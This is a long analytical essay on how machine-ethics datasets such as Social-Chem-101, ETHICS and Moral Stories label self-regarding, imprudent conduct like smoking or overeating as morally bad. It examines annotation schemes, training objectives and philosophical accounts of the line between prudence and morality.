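# Self-regarding and imprudent conduct labelled as immoral in machine-ethics datasets

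## Moral datasets for machines and the items in dispute

A machine-ethics dataset is a collection of short texts about human conduct, each paired with a human judgement of that conduct. Researchers use these datasets to train language models to predict moral judgements, or to test how well models already do so. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presents one of the larger datasets, Social-Chem-101, which holds about 292,000 short rules of everyday behaviour, such as "It's bad to smoke".

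Another rule in the same paper, "It is bad to betray a friend", uses the same word for its verdict, but a betrayed friend has a complaint against the betrayer. Someone who smokes alone on a balcony may be damaging their own lungs, and it is much less clear that anybody else has a complaint. The wording of the smoking rule leaves the meaning of "bad" open. It could mean imprudent, that is, bad by the standard of the smoker's own life, or morally wrong, so that blame or guilt would be fitting. The worker who wrote the rule may also have meant only that people frown on smoking, or may have been thinking of those who breathe the smoke.

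The dispute concerns self-regarding conduct, meaning conduct whose direct effects fall on the agent, or on others only with their free and informed consent. Some items about such conduct in moral datasets carry the same verdict as items about cruelty or theft. Whether they should depends on what morality covers, which is an old question in philosophy. Explaining how they received that verdict requires examining how people build datasets.

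### From text to label to model

A moral dataset is built from texts that each describe an action, in a few words or up to several paragraphs. Annotators write the text, judge the action, or do both. Most are paid crowdworkers recruited through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The label is the judgement recorded in a fixed form, such as a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong" or a point on a scale from "very bad" to "very good".

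Researchers then set part of the collection aside and use the rest for training. They usually start from a language model that has already learned general patterns from a very large body of text, and adjust it on the labelled items, a step known as fine-tuning. For texts *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, and a model with adjustable parameters θ, the standard procedure looks for parameters that make this quantity small:

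L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here p_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the annotators' label, given the text. The quantity shrinks as the model puts more probability on the annotators' labels. The researchers then run the model on the items they set aside and count how often its answer matches the label.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) followed this procedure in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, with a dataset called ETHICS. One of their smaller models gave a probability of 99.7% that "I kicked my dog" describes something clearly wrong. On everyday moral scenarios, a larger model, RoBERTa-large, matched the label 90.4% of the time on the ordinary test items and 63.4% on a harder set, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3, given labelled examples in the prompt (32 for short scenarios, eight for long ones) instead of fine-tuning, scored 73.3% and 66.0%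 on the same two sets. All of these scores measure agreement with annotators, so if an annotator marks smoking as wrong, for whatever reason, "wrong" becomes the correct answer.

### Five collections from 2020 and 2021

ETHICS has over 130,000 examples, divided into tasks on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the short commonsense items, crowdworkers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Five other workers relabelled each item, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed. The longer items come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. ETHICS includes only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

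Social-Chem-101 is a dataset of rules of thumb, which are short sentences that pair a judgement with an action. Forbes and colleagues collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a corpus of simple stories and the newspaper advice column Dear Abby, and asked workers to write one to five rules for each. Workers also labelled the rules for things such as how bad the action is, whether it is legal and how many people would probably agree. The 137 workers were a fairly narrow group, as 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America, which matters for subjects like drink, diet and thrift because customs around them vary a good deal.

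*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) draws on the same kind of forum. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from people who wanted to know whether they had broken a norm, 626,714 judgements by members of the community, and 10,000 simple dilemmas. The labels preserve the spread of opinion, so an anecdote can be, for example, 70% "in the wrong". Most people who post there have fallen out with somebody, so the dataset probably has fewer purely self-regarding items than Social-Chem-101.

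Emelin and colleagues built *Moral Stories* (2020) out of short narratives. Each has a norm, a situation, an intention, and two ways of acting on the intention, each with a consequence. One action follows the norm, and the other breaks it and is labelled "immoral". According to Fitzgerald's *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (2024), the writers started from randomly chosen rules in Social-Chem-101. A remark about what is bad can therefore become the standard by which an action counts as immoral.

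The Commonsense Norm Bank followed in 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe it as 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements and call it a "moral textbook" for machines. They used it to train Delphi, a system that answers questions about everyday conduct. When they wrote the paper, the public had already sent Delphi's online demonstration more than four million queries. Fitzgerald lists Social-Chem-101, ETHICS and *Moral Stories* among the Norm Bank's sources, so the same rule about smoking could reach Delphi both as a standalone rule and inside a story.

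Researchers still use tests of this kind on models newer than those of 2020. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a separate section on machine ethics in its benchmark for large language models, alongside truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy.

### Four groups of disputed items

The items fall roughly into four groups: diet and substances, physical risk, laziness and unused talent, and money or other lifestyle choices. The published examples illustrate some of these groups better than others.

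The clearest cases concern diet and substances. Social-Chem-101 contains the rules "It's bad to smoke", "You shouldn't smoke weed" and "It's bad for your health to smoke cigarettes". The last is openly a prudential judgement, and few people would dispute it. Without the words "for your health", it would be close to the first rule, which is in dispute. In another entry, a worker wrote that it is "wrong" to pretend to smoke because smoking is unhealthy and nobody should idolise smokers.

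For physical risk, ETHICS has a relevant item in its well-being task, where workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. Eating an apple ranked above eating a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. Eating detergent is dangerous, mainly to the eater, and the label records how well or badly things go for that person, not whether the act was wrong. The same sentence would have needed a different label in the commonsense task, where workers had to decide whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. None of the rules that Forbes and colleagues print condemns a dangerous sport or stunt, so physical risk has weaker support from published examples than smoking has.

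Laziness appears in Social-Chem-101's guidance for writers, which includes the rule "It's irresponsible to avoid the chores you are assigned", prompted by someone who never takes out the trash. This case is only partly self-regarding, since somebody assigned the chores and a housemate probably ends up doing them. The companion rule, that people generally have to keep a clean home, would apply even to someone who lives alone. Unused talent comes up less directly, in a sample situation about a person who does not want to take the tests for college. The model rule for that situation is only that stress about exams is normal.

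The example about money is "Spending money on jewelry if you can't afford it". Forbes and colleagues use it to show workers what "pressure against" means on a scale of cultural pressure, which is separate from the scale of good and bad. The example therefore shows that people discourage the purchase, but not that an annotator called it bad. Forbes and colleagues found that workers judged some actions good or bad but felt no cultural pressure about them, and felt pressure about others that they judged morally neutral. The jewellery purchase is also an uncertain case of self-regarding conduct, because a buyer with children or creditors is spending money that other people have a claim to.

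Some items fit none of the four groups. In Social-Chem-101, a Reddit user's confession that she felt threatened by prettier women led to the rule "It's bad to feel threatened". The feeling hurts the person who has it, and she may not be able to help it. Another rule in the dataset for the same situation says that it is normal to feel intimidated by others.

### What training leaves out

Training on a verdict uses the text and the label, but not the annotator's reason, which does not appear in the formula for L(θ). Suppose one worker marks solitary smoking as bad because it shortens the smoker's life, another because intemperance is a vice, and a third because of the smell in the stairwell. All three supply the same *y*, which moves the model's parameters in the same direction. If a fourth worker marks theft as bad, the label is again the same. A model may still learn from the wording of the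 texts that smoking and theft differ, but it cannot learn this from the labels.

Checking for agreement does not fix this. ETHICS keeps an item only if four out of five workers agree on the verdict. All five could agree that somebody should not have eaten detergent but mean only that it was stupid, and the item would still pass.

Fitzgerald found some evidence that a classifier can keep its verdict after the reason for it has been removed. He took a classifier trained on *Moral Stories* that was 99.55% accurate on 2,000 original test items, and changed small details so that, in his judgement, the right label flipped. In one story, a child gives cigarettes to her classmates, against a norm that one should not pressure people to start smoking. Fitzgerald replaced the cigarettes with candy cigarettes, which removes the point of the norm. The classifier was right on only six of the 23 items in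 which he swapped an object (26%). The figure is rough, because the sample is small and Fitzgerald made the changes and chose the new labels himself. But it fits the worry that such a model bases its verdict more on surface features of a text, such as the mention of cigarettes, than on what makes the action objectionable.

Social-Chem-101 is a partial exception because its extra labels, which include a category for advice, record something about the kind of judgement each rule makes. Forbes and colleagues trained their models on these labels together with the text. Anyone who reuses the rules but keeps only the verdicts loses that information.

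### How common the items are

Forbes and colleagues report that a search of Social-Chem-101 for words beginning with "smok" returned 451 rules, about one in 650. They print nine of these, chosen at random. Three are about smoke that other people have to breathe, for example in a car or indoors. One is praise for a person who warns a coworker about the dangers, and one is the odd rule about pretending to smoke. The other four are about the smoker's own choice, with no mention of harm to anyone else.

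At four out of nine, about 200 of the rules on smoking would be self-regarding. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 85 and 330, and another reader might sort the nine differently. The smoking estimate also does not apply to overeating, idleness or reckless hobbies. The labels in Social-Chem-101 do not record who bears the effects of an action, so filtering the data cannot produce a total for self-regarding items. Estimating that total would require reading a random sample of the rules with a negative verdict.

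## Self-regarding, imprudent and immoral: three different distinctions

Someone who marks smoking as "bad" may be answering any of three questions: who bears the effects, whether the smoking goes against the smoker's own good or against morality, and how strong the verdict is, since an act can be regrettable without breaking any requirement. These questions are easy to treat as one because the most familiar cases follow two patterns. Cruelty hurts other people, is immoral and breaks a requirement, whereas smoking by oneself hurts the smoker, is imprudent and is perhaps no more than regrettable. In less familiar cases, the answers combine in other ways.

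### Effects, standards and requirements

Self-regarding and other-regarding conduct differ in who bears the direct effects. Indirect effects are excluded because almost everything people do eventually affects others, so counting them would leave very little conduct self-regarding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* gives the example of recreational drugs, which may harm others by supporting the criminal activity of the people who profit from selling them. Calling an act self-regarding also does not criticise it, since reading a novel alone is as self-regarding as smoking alone.

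Prudential and moral judgements are based on different kinds of reasons. *What Are Moral Reasons?* (Darwall, 2017) gives an example in which it is likely to rain and the only umbrella within reach belongs to somebody else. Comfort and convenience favour taking it, but doing so might be theft, and the owner could justifiably resent it. What a person prudentially ought to do depends only on their own good, so they may well have prudential reason to take the umbrella, although morally they ought to leave it.

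People can have prudential reasons to do things they don't want to do. Darwall mentions the psychologist Walter Mischel's "marshmallow" experiments, in which subjects could get a larger benefit later if they gave up a smaller one now. Some did not want to wait, but they still had a prudential reason to. Similarly, a smoker who doesn't want to stop may be acting imprudently, and an annotator can say so without making a moral judgement.

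"Bad" can describe anything regrettable, while "wrong" means that somebody has violated a requirement. In chapter V of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill compared duty to a debt, which other people may exact. He contrasted it with things that we would like people to do, and may even despise them for not doing, while admitting that they are not bound to do them. Darwall finds a similar contrast in the early seventeenth-century philosopher Francisco Suárez, who separated law from counsel. Most people who tell a friend to eat less are giving counsel, and stronger reasons would make it better counsel without turning it into law.

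The following cases show how the distinctions cross.

| Case | Who bears the direct effects | Prudent? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climber without dependants makes a dangerous climb alone | The climber | Doubtful: it depends on the risk and on how much climbing adds to the climber's life | No, unless people have moral duties to themselves |
| The same climber has small children | The climber and the children | Doubtful, for the same reasons | Arguably, because the children have a claim to the climber's care |
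| Someone carelessly invests their own spare money | The investor | No | No, on most views |
| Someone steals an umbrella in the rain, with no risk of discovery | The owner | Yes | Yes |
| A drunk driver gets home without hitting anybody | Other road users, who face a risk they did not accept, and the driver | No | Yes |
| Someone who promised a friend to stop drinking has a drink | Mainly the drinker, though the friend loses what the promise assured | Usually not | Yes, unless the friend has released them or a stronger obligation applies |

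The two climbers may take the same risk with the same skill, so if only the second does wrong, the children must be the reason. The investor is careless but wrongs nobody, while the thief benefits from doing wrong, so imprudence and immorality can each occur without the other.

Wrong conduct and bad results can occur separately. A drunk driver acts wrongly even on a drive that has no bad results, because the driver had no right to expose other people to that risk. A sober and careful driver who hits a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van has done nothing wrong, although the result is terrible.

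In the case of the promise, the drink harms the drinker's own body, but it is wrong because the friend has a claim to have the promise kept. Mill lists breaking faith with someone among the recognised kinds of injustice, although he adds that a stronger obligation can override the duty to keep faith and that the other person can forfeit the claim. Without the promise, the drink is much like the careless investment. A dataset item worded only as "having a drink after deciding to stop" would leave out the promise, which is the fact that matters most.

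None of these cases is a clearly wrong act that affects only the agent, breaks no promise and ignores nobody's claim. Many of the disputed dataset items would have to be acts of this kind for the label "wrong" to be correct. Whether such acts exist depends partly on what makes a judgement a moral one, and philosophers have given several competing accounts of that.

### Punishment, guilt and blame

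Suppose a man lives alone and eats until he feels sick most evenings. He has no eating disorder and could stop if he tried. Nobody depends on him, and he pays for his own food and medical care. He knows that he is probably shortening his life, and every morning he wishes he had eaten less. He is clearly imprudent, but the accounts differ over whether he could also be doing something morally wrong.

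Mill held that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. Hardly anyone would want the law to punish this man. It is less clear whether his conscience ought to trouble him, and because Mill includes conscience, Mill's test does not by itself exclude a wrong without a victim. For Mill, only injustice, which he treats as one branch of wrongdoing, requires an identifiable person whose right has been violated.

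However, Mill gives us other ways to criticise the man. He separates morality from what he calls "Expediency and Worthiness". The overeating is inexpedient because it reduces happiness, and people may also think it unworthy, but neither makes it wrong. Mill particularly needs this separation because utilitarians count the agent's own happiness along with everybody else's. If it were always wrong to produce less happiness than one could, the overeating would be wrong even if the man lived on a desert island. According to *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism*, Mill distinguished "immorality" from "simple inexpediency" to fit common-sense ideas about imperfection and partiality into his theory. He can therefore say that the man would do better to stop without saying that he must. Mill did limit morality to conduct that affects others, but this follows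 from the rest of his moral and political theory, including *On Liberty*, and not from the link with punishment.

The contemporary philosopher Allan Gibbard explains moral judgement in terms of feelings, where Mill uses punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people who make moral judgements express their acceptance of norms for feeling guilt and anger. Someone who judges the overeating wrong therefore accepts that the man should feel guilty about it and that anger at him would be appropriate. Regret or disgust would not be enough. A friend who found out would more likely be worried than angry, so many people who call overeating bad are probably not making a moral judgement in Gibbard's sense. But someone brought up to regard gluttony as a sin might accept both norms, and would then be making a moral judgement.

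This account has trouble distinguishing guilt from regret. The philosopher John Skorupski has argued that we may need moral concepts to understand guilt and anger. If guilt is the feeling of having done wrong, then asking whether the man should feel guilty, and not just sorry, amounts to asking whether he did wrong, and we would have to answer that question before we could apply the test.

Darwall's account is the most precise of the three. He holds that an act is wrong if and only if it is of a kind that would be blameworthy if the agent had no adequate excuse. Someone can therefore act wrongly without being blameworthy. If the man had an eating disorder, it might excuse him, but it would not by itself show that overeating is permissible.

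Darwall uses "blame" to mean something narrower than criticism. To blame someone is to hold them to account and implicitly demand that they hold themselves to account, for example by feeling guilt. He adds that we cannot coherently blame a person while accepting that they had sufficient reason for what they did. The man lacked sufficient reason, since even he thinks he had no good reason to eat so much, but the careless investor lacked it too. Acting without sufficient reason is therefore not enough for blame, and other people must also be in a position to demand that the person act differently.

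Darwall allows that a man can be answerable to others even when he has not injured anyone. *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* separates obligations to a particular person, who can hold us to account for them, from obligations in general, for which we answer to the moral community. A review of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this distinction as crucial if the theory is to cover moral obligation as a whole, and not only the claims that individuals have on each other. A purely self-regarding wrong is therefore possible on Darwall's account. Anyone who thinks the overeating is an example has to explain why the rest of us may demand that the man eat less, when advising him to would seem more natural. Kant's followers try to explain this by appealing to duties to oneself.

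Darwall also allows for moral criticism that falls short of blame. Paul Gauguin left his family to paint in Tahiti. We can think less of him morally for this without holding that he did wrong, and consistently accept that his art gave him sufficient reason to go. An annotator who thinks less of a glutton may be making a similar judgement, which is moral in a sense but would be overstated by the label "wrong".

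Portmore (2019), in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, raises a difficulty for all such accounts, because people blame themselves for non-moral failings as well as moral ones. His examples are bad taste in art, poor athletic performance and "gustatory self-indulgence", the last of which is very close to the present case. A tennis player who is furious with herself over a double fault does not think she has acted immorally. If Portmore is right, the man's self-reproach is weak evidence that he has done anything morally wrong, and a defender of the blame test must say which kind of blame counts. Darwall can do so, because his kind of blame includes a demand and makes guilt appropriate. But annotators who have only the words "bad" and "wrong" to choose from are unlikely to make this distinction.

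### Judgements that override everything else

Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, divides the features that philosophers attribute to morality into formal ones, which concern the kind of judgement it is, and material ones, which concern its subject matter. The philosopher R. M. Hare relied on formal features. He held that a moral "ought" is prescriptive, meaning that it tells someone what to do; universalisable, meaning that whoever uses it must judge all relevantly similar cases alike; and overriding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought that sincerely agreeing that a person ought to do something is having an overriding desire that they do it.

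Suppose a neighbour says the man ought to stop overeating. Her judgement is moral in Hare's sense only if she wants him to stop more than she wants anything that conflicts with it, and is ready to prescribe the same for herself in his situation. If she meets both conditions, the judgement is moral even though his overeating affects nobody else. Hare thought people could direct moral disapproval at anything.

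Ordinary health advice can have the same form as a moral judgement. "Anyone with his heart condition ought to eat less" is both prescriptive and universal, so only overridingness can distinguish the two. But someone obsessed with health may want people to eat well more than anything else. Hare would then have to count this person's dietary advice as moral, which seems mistaken.

Overeating also illustrates what critics see as the most obvious problem with Hare's view. Every evening the man agrees that he ought to stop, and then he carries on. This should not happen if sincere agreement involves an overriding desire, and so an intention when he applies it to himself. Hare first replied that such people either cannot help what they do or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. We have supposed that the man can help it, so he would have to be using the weakened sense. That is hard to accept of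 someone who seems to mean what he says. Hare later allowed that different things go wrong in different cases of weak will.

In his later work Hare gave a procedure for reaching moral conclusions. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a web page on a book by his son, describes it as "universalized prudence". We work out what prudence recommends from the point of view of each person the action affects, and then give those points of view equal weight. In the present case the overeating affects only the man himself, so the moral answer is the same as the prudential one, and he morally ought to eat less because it would be better for him. According to the same page, Hare admitted that his theory had no place for ideals. He therefore could not appeal to an ideal of temperance to explain why the overeating might be worse than a mistake about the man's own interests.

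### Other people's interests

Other philosophers define morality by its subject matter. G. J. Warnock argued in *The Object of Morality* (1971) that the purpose of morality is to make up for people's limited sympathies. People care much more about themselves and those close to them than about everybody else, and life goes badly for all of them if nothing counteracts this. Principles against harming or deceiving others help to do that. The man's overeating is not due to limited sympathy for other people, so for Warnock it would not be a moral failing of the central kind, however foolish it was.

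Someone who takes this view can still criticise the man's overeating as irrational without calling it immoral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account of rationality on which an act is irrational if it harms the agent and brings no compensating benefit to anyone. The overeating is irrational on this account if the pleasure of the meals does not make up for the damage.

Philippa Foot's papers of the late 1950s are often read alongside Warnock, but they set a looser limit on what can be judged morally. She argued against Hare that moral disapproval needs some connection with human good and harm, which includes the man's own good. In "Moral Beliefs" she named prudence and temperance as virtues that benefit the person who has them. By this standard, his overeating is the right kind of subject for moral criticism, although this does not establish that it is wrong.

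The case for limiting morality to conduct that affects others rests on the premise that a moral code must be one that all rational people would put forward for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that they would all support rules about behaviour that does not affect them, and suggests that belief in such rules may be a holdover from religion. One weakness in this argument is that people do care how strangers' lives go, and some might support a rule against self-destruction for that reason. The encyclopedia calls the limit controversial and says that it probably should not be part of the definition of morality, even if the correct moral theory turns out to include it. That seems right, because someone who condemns gluttony as a sin can understand the word "morality" and still disagree with Warnock about what is wrong.

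The choice between these accounts affects how we read a label. Suppose an annotator sincerely regards overeating as wrong and thinks that the man should feel guilty and that others may be angry with him. Gibbard would count this as a moral judgement, though possibly a mistaken one. If we defined morality strictly by other people's interests, it would not be a moral judgement, and the item would not belong in the dataset.

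### The objection that prudence is part of morality

These distinctions assume that prudence and morality are separate, but there is an old objection to that. Socrates began by asking how one should live. That question covers a person's whole life, so someone who shortens their life by overeating has answered it badly. Bernard Williams took up the question in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He treated ethics as the broad subject and morality, with its focus on obligation and blame, as a narrow version of it that grew out of Christianity. If Williams is right, annotators who object to overeating may be using an older and better idea of ethics than the philosophers who want to exclude overeating from the subject.

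Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, also supports the objection. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he included egoism, the pursuit of one's own greatest happiness, among the rational methods of deciding what to do. He thought it was rational to pursue one's own good and also the good of all, and he despaired of showing that reason requires us to put morality first when the two conflict. On this view, prudence would have as much authority over our conduct as morality does. Sidgwick called this the "dualism of practical reason", and Skelton (2025) examines it in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, together with his argument for rational egoism.

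The best reply is to accept the wide question and deny that it makes overeating wrong. Darwall notes that there is a broad sense of "ethical" in which every reason for action is an ethical reason. In that sense the man's diet is an ethical matter, but so is whether to carry an umbrella, and nobody would blame a person for getting wet. Anyone who says that the man acts wrongly still has to show that he has broken a requirement. Sidgwick's dualism also fits this reply better than the objection, because he describes a conflict between one's own good and the good of all, and that conflict remains however we classify the two sides. Something can have great authority over our choices without being part of morality. Derek Parfit, whom Darwall quotes, called rational egoism an "external rival to morality".

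A follower of Williams could answer that this reply assumes the idea of blame that he criticised as parochial. Williams's historical claim is open to doubt, since the anthropologist James Laidlaw has observed that many features of the "morality system" are common outside the West. But even if Williams is right, the objection does not justify the label. If we give up the idea of moral wrongness, we also have to stop calling theft morally wrong, and say that the thief and the overeater both live badly, for different reasons. The objection gives annotators a good reason to say that overeating matters to how well a person lives, but no reason to mark it "wrong" on a form that uses the same word for stealing.

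## How annotation schemes merge bad, imprudent and wrong

Smoking and stealing can receive the same label for any of three reasons. Annotators may use a word like "bad" without deciding what they mean by it, or they may have a clear view that none of the available answers expresses. They may also record the difference correctly, but later researchers drop the field that contains it. The annotator instructions for Social-Chem-101 and ETHICS help distinguish these causes.

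### Writing a rule about smoking

Workers on Social-Chem-101 read a short description of a situation and wrote the rules it brought to mind. The rule "It's bad to smoke" might have come from a situation such as "smoking on my balcony after work", to use an invented example. Forbes and colleagues told workers to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old. Adults tell small children that it is bad to hit their sister and bad to eat sweets before dinner, and they are entitled to interfere in both cases because a child's health is an adult's responsibility. An adult smoker's health is mostly the smoker's own affair, but the rule does not mention age, and a model trained on it will apply it to adults.

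The required format also turned facts about health into judgements. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgement of that action. For a situation where a wife tells her husband not to buy his dream boat, Forbes and colleagues rejected "Boats are expensive" and accepted "It's mean to squash someone's dreams". They also rejected a sentence about studies showing that people do best on tests after seven hours' sleep, on the ground that rules should not be encyclopaedic knowledge. So a worker whose only thought about smoking is that it causes cancer cannot write just that. The format allows "It's bad for your health to smoke cigarettes", but it also allows "It's bad to smoke", which leaves out the reason.

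A rule also had to make sense without the situation behind it and apply to other situations. Forbes and colleagues gave "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" as an example of a rule that is too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" as one that is too vague. Generalising the smoking case removes the balcony, and so the information that nobody else was breathing the smoke. Some workers kept such facts, as in the rule "You should not smoke inside". The instructions allowed but did not require workers to write who would be harmed.

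A worker, usually not the one who wrote the rule, then separated the action ("smoking") from the judgement ("it's bad") and answered a series of questions about the rule and the action. The table lists the main questions, with answers a worker might have given.

| Field | What the worker decides | Possible answer for "It's bad to smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Whether the rule is about morality or ethics, social norms, advice, or just how things are | Advice, morality, or both |
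| Moral foundations | Which of five concerns fit the rule: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | Care, sanctity, or none |
| Social judgement | How good or bad the action is according to the rule | Bad |
| Agency | Whether the action is something people do or something that happens to them | Something people do |
| Anticipated agreement | What share of people would probably agree | 75–90% |
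| Cultural pressure | How much pressure the worker, or people they know, feel about the action | Pressure against |
| Legality | How legal the action is where the worker lives | Legal |

Workers also marked which person in the situation should heed the rule. This identifies whose conduct is in question, but not who bears its effects. The moral foundations don't record who bears them either. They come from a psychological theory on which moral judgement grows out of a few innate concerns. Forbes and colleagues define the first foundation as preventing or inflicting suffering, without specifying whose, so a worker could choose it for damage to the smoker's own lungs. Forbes and colleagues left out liberty and oppression, a sixth foundation added to the theory later, which might have let workers record that smoking is the smoker's own business.

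For the social judgement, Forbes and colleagues asked workers to transcribe the intent of the original rule, not their own opinion. Workers who disagreed with the rule could show this by estimating that few people would agree with it. This was a sensible way to try to preserve controversial opinions while marking them as controversial, but it means that the label "bad" on smoking is often one worker's interpretation of what someone else wrote. The second worker could only guess whether the writer meant "bad for you".

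### What "bad" covers on the five-point scale

The social-judgement scale runs from "very bad" to "very good". It defines "bad" as "Frowned upon, rude, unkind, bad", with littering and saying something mean to a friend as examples.

These four descriptions cover several kinds of criticism. Calling an action frowned upon reports other people's disapproval, which the speaker need not share. Rudeness is a breach of manners. Unkindness is usually a moral failing, though not always a serious one, and "bad" is the word that needed explaining. Smoking alone is neither rude nor unkind, but many people frown on it. A worker could therefore follow the instructions and label smoking "bad" without thinking it immoral, or even imprudent.

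The definitions of the other levels suggest that Forbes and colleagues mainly had conduct towards other people in mind. Very bad actions are spiteful, malicious or insulting, such as slashing tyres. Good ones are considerate, and very good ones are generous or self-sacrificing. The middle level is for what society generally expects, such as wearing clothes. A reckless solo climb is not spiteful, and taking one's own medicine is not considerate. A worker who thought the climb was unwise had no level for that judgement. Workers could mark a rule as confusing, vague or of low quality and skip it, as they did for 2% of rules, but those labels don't fit a clear rule about an imprudent act.

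The prompt for this field asked which level best matched the rule's original judgement, and did not contain the word "moral". But Forbes and colleagues describe the field as capturing "subjective moral judgment", and call it "moral judgment" in the caption to their main plots. A reader who sees only the plots would think annotators had judged a frowned-upon act morally bad.

One of the plots combines the judgement with the anticipated agreement:

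*x* = *j* × *g*

The score is *j* × *g*, where *j* is the social judgement, from −2 for "very bad" to 2 for "very good", and *g* is the level of agreement, from 0 for almost nobody to 4 for nearly everybody. If a worker marks smoking as bad (*j* = −1) and expects 75–90% of people to agree (*g* = 3), smoking scores −3, as does littering with the same answers. If the worker expects nearly everybody to agree about smoking, it scores −4, the same as a spiteful act marked "very bad" on which people are evenly split (−2 × 2). Forbes and colleagues admit in a footnote that multiplying ranked answers is not strictly legitimate, and they use the plot only as an illustration. It still shows how widespread agreement that something is unwise can look like moderately strong moral condemnation.

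### The Advice category

Social-Chem-101 has four categories for rules, and one of them, "Advice", is very close to a category for prudential judgements. Forbes and colleagues define it as "Prudent behaviors that are aimed at improving one's life" and give the example "It's good to take medicine your doctor prescribes." The judgement "It's bad for your health to smoke cigarettes" also fits the definition well. "Morality/Ethics" is defined separately, as rules or guiding principles of right or wrong conduct, so workers who noticed the difference between imprudent and wrong could record it.

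Workers could, however, tick any number of categories, from none to all four, though the instructions encouraged picking the best one or two. Allowing more than one is reasonable, since someone may sincerely think that smoking is both unwise and wrong. But a worker who was unsure which applied could also tick both, and the data would look the same.

Forbes and colleagues introduced the categories to separate morality and social norms, the topics they wanted, from advice and statements of how things are, which they wanted less. They warn in the appendix that the lines between categories are not always clear. They used all the data in their own experiments, but suggested that later users might filter it by category.

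The way they trained their models kept the category apart from the verdict. The category belongs to the rule and the social judgement belongs to the action. Forbes and colleagues wrote the full problem as follows:

p(*r*, *a*, *b*ᵣ, *b*ₐ | *s*) = p(*a*, *b*ₐ | *r*, *b*ᵣ, *s*) × p(*r*, *b*ᵣ | *s*)

Here *s* is the situation, *r* the rule, *a* the action, *b*ᵣ the labels on the rule and *b*ₐ the labels on the action. The first factor on the right describes a model that knows the rule and its category when it labels the action. Such a model could learn that "bad" means something different when the rule is advice. Forbes and colleagues thought that this task gave too much away, because an action is so closely related to its rule, and turned to a harder one:

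p(*a*, *b*ₐ | *s*)

This version omits *r* and *b*ᵣ. A model trained on it can learn that smoking is bad without receiving the label that marks the rule as advice. The models that generated rules, which were separate from those that labelled actions, did receive the category and could produce a rule of a requested kind.

A smaller technical choice by Forbes and colleagues had a similar effect. They gave each label its own token, a unit that the model reads and writes like a word. Before training, they set the numbers representing the "bad" token equal to those for the ordinary English word. The label therefore started with whatever mixture of meanings the model had learned for that word from general text.

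The evaluation by Forbes and colleagues gives a rough idea of how consistently people apply the categories. Human raters checked whether rules matched their labels, and Forbes and colleagues scored the match from 0 to 1. Rules picked at random from the dataset, with their own labels, scored 0.73 for category. When the labels came instead from the situation being tested, which was unrelated to the random rule, the score was 0.59, probably close to chance. The corresponding scores for social judgement were 0.57 and 0.27, so the raters' advantage over chance was larger for good and bad than for category. This measure is indirect, but it suggests that annotators found it harder to say what kind of rule they were reading than how favourable it was.

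The category still carries some information. Forbes and colleagues used a trained model to generate rules for 50,000 political news headlines. The model produced slightly more advice and slightly less morality for headlines from more reliable sources, which is consistent with earlier research on news. The correlations were tiny (0.033 and −0.022) but statistically significant. If workers had ticked the boxes at random, the model could not have learned this pattern from their labels.

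The most useful figure would be the number of rules that workers categorised as advice while marking the action as bad. Forbes and colleagues plot social judgement against agreement, cultural pressure and legality, but not against category. A high number would mean that many "bad" labels were openly prudential and that a filter could remove them. A low number would be harder to interpret, because workers may have seldom condemned imprudence, categorised it as morality when they did, or tended to phrase advice positively, as in the example about medicine.

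### "Clearly wrong" and "should not" in ETHICS

The commonsense part of ETHICS has a single verdict, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe in several ways. Writers of the short scenarios had to think of something "clearly wrong", a model has to predict whether the narrator clearly "should not" have acted that way, and the Reddit voters judged who was "in the wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the task to predicting whether people would react positively or negatively to the event.

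These descriptions all fit theft and cruelty, but some may not fit self-regarding conduct. If a man smokes a packet of cigarettes alone on his balcony, most people would probably say that he should not have, and react somewhat negatively. Fewer would call it clearly wrong, and it would be odd to say that he was in the wrong, because that phrase normally implies a quarrel with somebody. Whether the scenario deserves the negative label depends on which description we use.

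"Should not" is especially ambiguous because people use it for prudence, manners and morality. Fitzgerald unintentionally gives an example when explaining how Aristotle thought about ethical deliberation. His sample argument starts from the premise "unhealthy foods should be avoided", adds that a particular food is unhealthy, and concludes that this food should be avoided. The argument is valid for any kind of "should" as long as the premise and conclusion use the same kind, so if the premise is only dietary advice, the conclusion is too.

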